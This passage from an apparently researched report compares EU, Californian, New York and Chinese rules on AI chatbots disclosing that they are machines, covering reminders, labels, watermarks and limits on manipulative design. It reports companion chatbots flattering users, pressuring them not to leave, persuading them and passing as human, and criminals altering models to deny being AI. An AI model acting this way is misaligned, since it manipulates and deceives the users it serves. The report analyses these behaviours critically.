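| New York | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | No |
| China | No set time, plus pop-ups if the user shows signs of dependence | No |

China also requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the reminder as being for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, the requirement applies to all users.

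The penalties differ widely. A company that breaks the EU's rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. China's measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, so the more serious threat to a large company is the authorities' power to shut down its service.

### Duties that depend on detection

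California's lawmakers added the "reasonable person" test while revising the bill. A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes a version that gave every user a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after. By September, a draft summarised by the California Legislature required those notices only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot was human. The final law keeps that condition for the general notice and requires reminders only for users the company knows are minors.

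A duty with such a condition covers more chatbots as they become harder to recognise. If "misled" meant that more than half of people were fooled, for example, the law would have covered GPT-4.5 when it was given the persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's side-by-side tests. California sets no percentage. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply the test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway.

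The judges in those tests knew that one of their partners was a machine. Ordinary users get no such warning, so tests like these probably underestimate how often a chatbot would mislead them. The European Commission similarly warns in its guidelines that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

In the EU, a company must tell people they are dealing with a machine unless that is obvious. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", partly because people find it increasingly hard to tell machines from humans. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify for the exception, as can a character in a single-player video game, but a robot pet that looks very like a real animal can't.

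Companies also can't rely on the exception if the chatbot's users include children, elderly people or others who are less likely to realize it is a machine. This excludes most chatbots for the general public, so most already fall under Europe's disclosure duty. Few more would come under it if people became even worse at detecting machines, whereas California's duty could expand more.

The EU's test for deep fakes is stricter still, because content may need a label even if it would fool only part of its likely audience. For example, a cloned voice that convinces children but not their parents could count as a deep fake.

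Users can also learn from the setting that a chatbot is an AI. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion knows what it is, however human it sounds. California's general notice may therefore not apply to many of the users most likely to become attached, unless a character convinces them that it is a real person. New York avoids this problem by requiring the notice for all users.

California's condition also lets companies choose between making a chatbot less human-like and adding a notice. A notice is far cheaper, so the law gives them little reason to change the design.

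Regulators need current evidence about what people can detect in order to apply these tests well. The Commission's guidelines allow researchers to gather it by exempting AI systems built solely for research. Their example is a study of whether people can tell AI from human speakers, which wouldn't work if participants had to be told which speakers were AI.

### The case for telling people

One reason to tell people they are talking to a machine is consent. Someone who confides in another person has chosen whom to tell. They lose that choice if the listener is secretly a machine, even if its reply is helpful. People care who answers. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, they chose a human more often than an AI. A user might also be happy to tell a stranger about an affair but not want a company to store the story.

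Disclosure also makes fraud harder. A legal duty to disclose applies to the companies that supply the models, even if criminals ignore it, and a model that always discloses that it is an AI is less useful for a romance scam. The protection is limited, because a gang could alter a downloadable model to deny being an AI, and the EU's duty would then have no practical effect. Gangs can also keep using human workers.

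The third reason is fair reliance. The Commission says the chatbot notice is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much and calibrate their trust. The experiments only partly support this, because in the flattery study people trusted a supposed AI less but were swayed just as much.

People may need to know a chatbot's purpose more than they need to know that it is an AI. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, telling people that the chatbot was an AI made no difference, but telling them that it had been instructed to persuade halved its influence. None of the four kinds of disclosure covers purpose. The Commission's guidance on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as negotiating a contract, comes closest. Under it, agents should disclose whom they are acting for as well as that they are machines. A companion app could tell users that its maker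 earns more when they stay longer, or that a company has paid for it to recommend a product.

### What labels cost and what they miss

Labeling a helpful reply as machine-written can make it less comforting, and someone with nobody else to talk to may need that comfort badly. But if the source is hidden, the comfort depends on the person not knowing it, and they might feel worse if they found out later. The loss of comfort is also a weaker objection to labels in companion apps, whose users can feel less lonely even though they know they are talking to a machine. Some people may prefer a machine because they worry less about being judged.

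People may also overlook labels, as many did in the first labelling experiment by Festor and colleagues. Larger and more frequent labels might help at first, but the Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people get used to notices and stop seeing them. Its guidelines rule out some easily missed disclosures, such as a line in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant".

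A missing label can also mislead people. Suppose machines write 500 of 1,000 messages, and 400 of those 500 carry a label. A reader who assumes that all 600 unlabelled messages are human will be wrong about 100 of them, or one in six. If compliance improves and 490 machine messages carry labels, the reader will be wrong about only 10 of 510. But those ten could do the most damage, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to leave the label off, and readers will have less cause to doubt an unlabelled message.

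### Do reminders help lonely users?

Supporters of reminders think they can help even users who know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores argues that these users still begin to treat an AI companion like a human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. His first claim fits the experiments by Nass and colleagues on politeness to computers.

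Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, doubt that mandatory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot will do much for people who knowingly sought one out. They also worry that reminders could further distress people who are already isolated. They accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, but want companies to choose the wording and timing carefully. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper, published in February 2026.

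WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that they also worry that people who are reminded that a chatbot is artificial may reveal more intimate information to it, and that the law doesn't protect those conversations as it protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer.

Bores and the two researchers could both be right about what a reminder does. If it weakens someone's attachment, as Bores hopes, it may also hurt them by taking away some of the relationship's comfort. They may be better off if they then close the app and call a friend, but if they have no friend to call, they may just feel lonelier.

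Existing experiments give only indirect evidence about reminders:

- The AI label in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr changed nothing, which supports the view that reminders are ineffective. But the study measured persuasion, not attachment.
- In the experiment by Kleinert et al., people who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it and wrote less. This gives Bores some support, and counts slightly against the worry about intimate disclosures. But those participants were learning what their partner was, whereas a reminder repeats something the user knows.
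- Raveendhran and Foulk found that people worried less about being judged when they thought a supportive message came from an AI. That makes it more plausible that reminders could encourage people to reveal more.

The arguments for and against reminders are therefore both reasonable, but neither has much direct evidence behind it. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

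Most companion users will rarely see a three-hour reminder, judging by the short sessions in the MIT Media Lab survey. Under New York's law, someone who talks to a companion from 8 p.m. until 11:30 p.m. must get two notices, while someone who has 20 separate ten-minute chats in a day needs to get only one, despite spending almost as long on the app. The reminders will mostly reach people with unusually long sessions, who may be both the most dependent and the most easily hurt. China's pop-ups target such users even more directly.

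Researchers could settle some of this with a trial. They could randomly assign people who already use AI companions to get one notice on the first day that the companion is a machine, regular reminders that it is, or regular suggestions to take a break that don't mention machines. They would need to track loneliness and contact with other people for several weeks, because a reminder might upset someone briefly but help later.

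California's reminders for minors combine a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the chatbot isn't human. If young people's use falls, it will be hard to tell which message caused the change. The annual reports that California will require from July 2027 won't help, because they cover safety procedures and referrals to crisis services, not reminders.

### Limits on manipulative design

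An AI companion can pressure someone to stay even when a notice above the chat identifies it as a machine. China's measures forbid the pressure itself. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Companies also may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing their social lives a goal of the service.

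The rule about leaving is the easiest to enforce because a regulator can test compliance. It could repeat the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues every year and publish the results.

Excessive flattery is harder to define. A regulator could compare a chatbot's approval with people's, as Cheng and colleagues did, but would still have to decide how much extra approval is too much. The result would also depend on who those people are, since a friend and a stranger on Reddit may react very differently to the same story.

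Rules that are too broad could also prevent useful behaviour. The July 2025 version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging greater use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. The first restriction could have affected an app that encourages a shy person to practise conversation every day. The final law contains neither restriction.

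The same difficulty applies to individual features. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer group BEUC, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It links engagement that resembles a relationship to features such as memory, constant availability and mirroring of the user's emotions. But memory also lets a companion ask how yesterday's exam went, so banning its use to make people feel guilty about leaving would do less damage than banning it altogether.

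China bans companies from offering virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. The ban protects minors whether or not they understand that the character is a machine, but only if the company can tell that they are minors. California's reminders have the same weakness, because they apply only to users the company knows are minors.

### Marks that software can read

Provenance marks record where content came from, so they don't rely on people recognising machine writing or voices. A company can attach information to a file, hide a pattern in the content itself (a watermark), or keep a record of what its system produced. Each method can fail, and Faegre Drinker reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking.

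The marks help only if someone checks them. The EU requires companies to show the result of a check by "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the moment when a person wants to verify the content and opens a detection tool. Someone who suspects nothing won't open one. A messaging app could check every message automatically, but Article 50 doesn't require this of platforms that only carry other people's content, though the Commission encourages them to help users detect AI-generated content.

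Marks work less well for a short condolence message than for a picture. Information attached to a file disappears when someone copies the text into another app. A watermark in the choice of words can survive copying, but two sentences may be too short for reliable detection, and the sender can rewrite them. As with visible labels, a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the message.

A mark also can't show whether the sender meant what the message expresses, or how much of the work the sender did. But the EU exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so using AI to correct a letter's spelling shouldn't get the whole letter marked as machine-made.

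### Less human-like expression

Companies could also make their chatbots seem less human. Philosophy News' *The precautionary approach to AI* argues that developers should have to give credible reasons why human-like features are beneficial and not unduly risky. With a synthetic-sounding voice, listeners can tell throughout a conversation that they are talking to a machine, without being interrupted by a notice. A notice alone may not be enough. A post by the Uehiro Oxford Institute expresses doubt that even better-designed warnings can overcome people's deep tendency to treat chatbots as human.

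Making chatbots less human-like can reduce their benefit to users, because empathetic expression was part of what relieved loneliness in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* identifies this as a tension for regulators, since companion chatbots rely on human-like cues.

Slightly toning down an extremely affectionate companion could also make users more attached to it, because moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment in the trials by Kirk and colleagues. Regulators would need to test the effect of a change instead of assuming that a less human-like companion is always safer.

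A more selective approach would let companion chatbots express understanding but not make claims that only a being with feelings or a life of its own could truthfully make. A chatbot could still write "That sounds exhausting, especially after the week you've had," which can be accurate whoever writes it, but not "I've been lonely without you," which is false if the chatbot wasn't lonely. It is unclear whether a chatbot limited in this way would relieve loneliness as well, or whether its users would leave for one that still made such claims.
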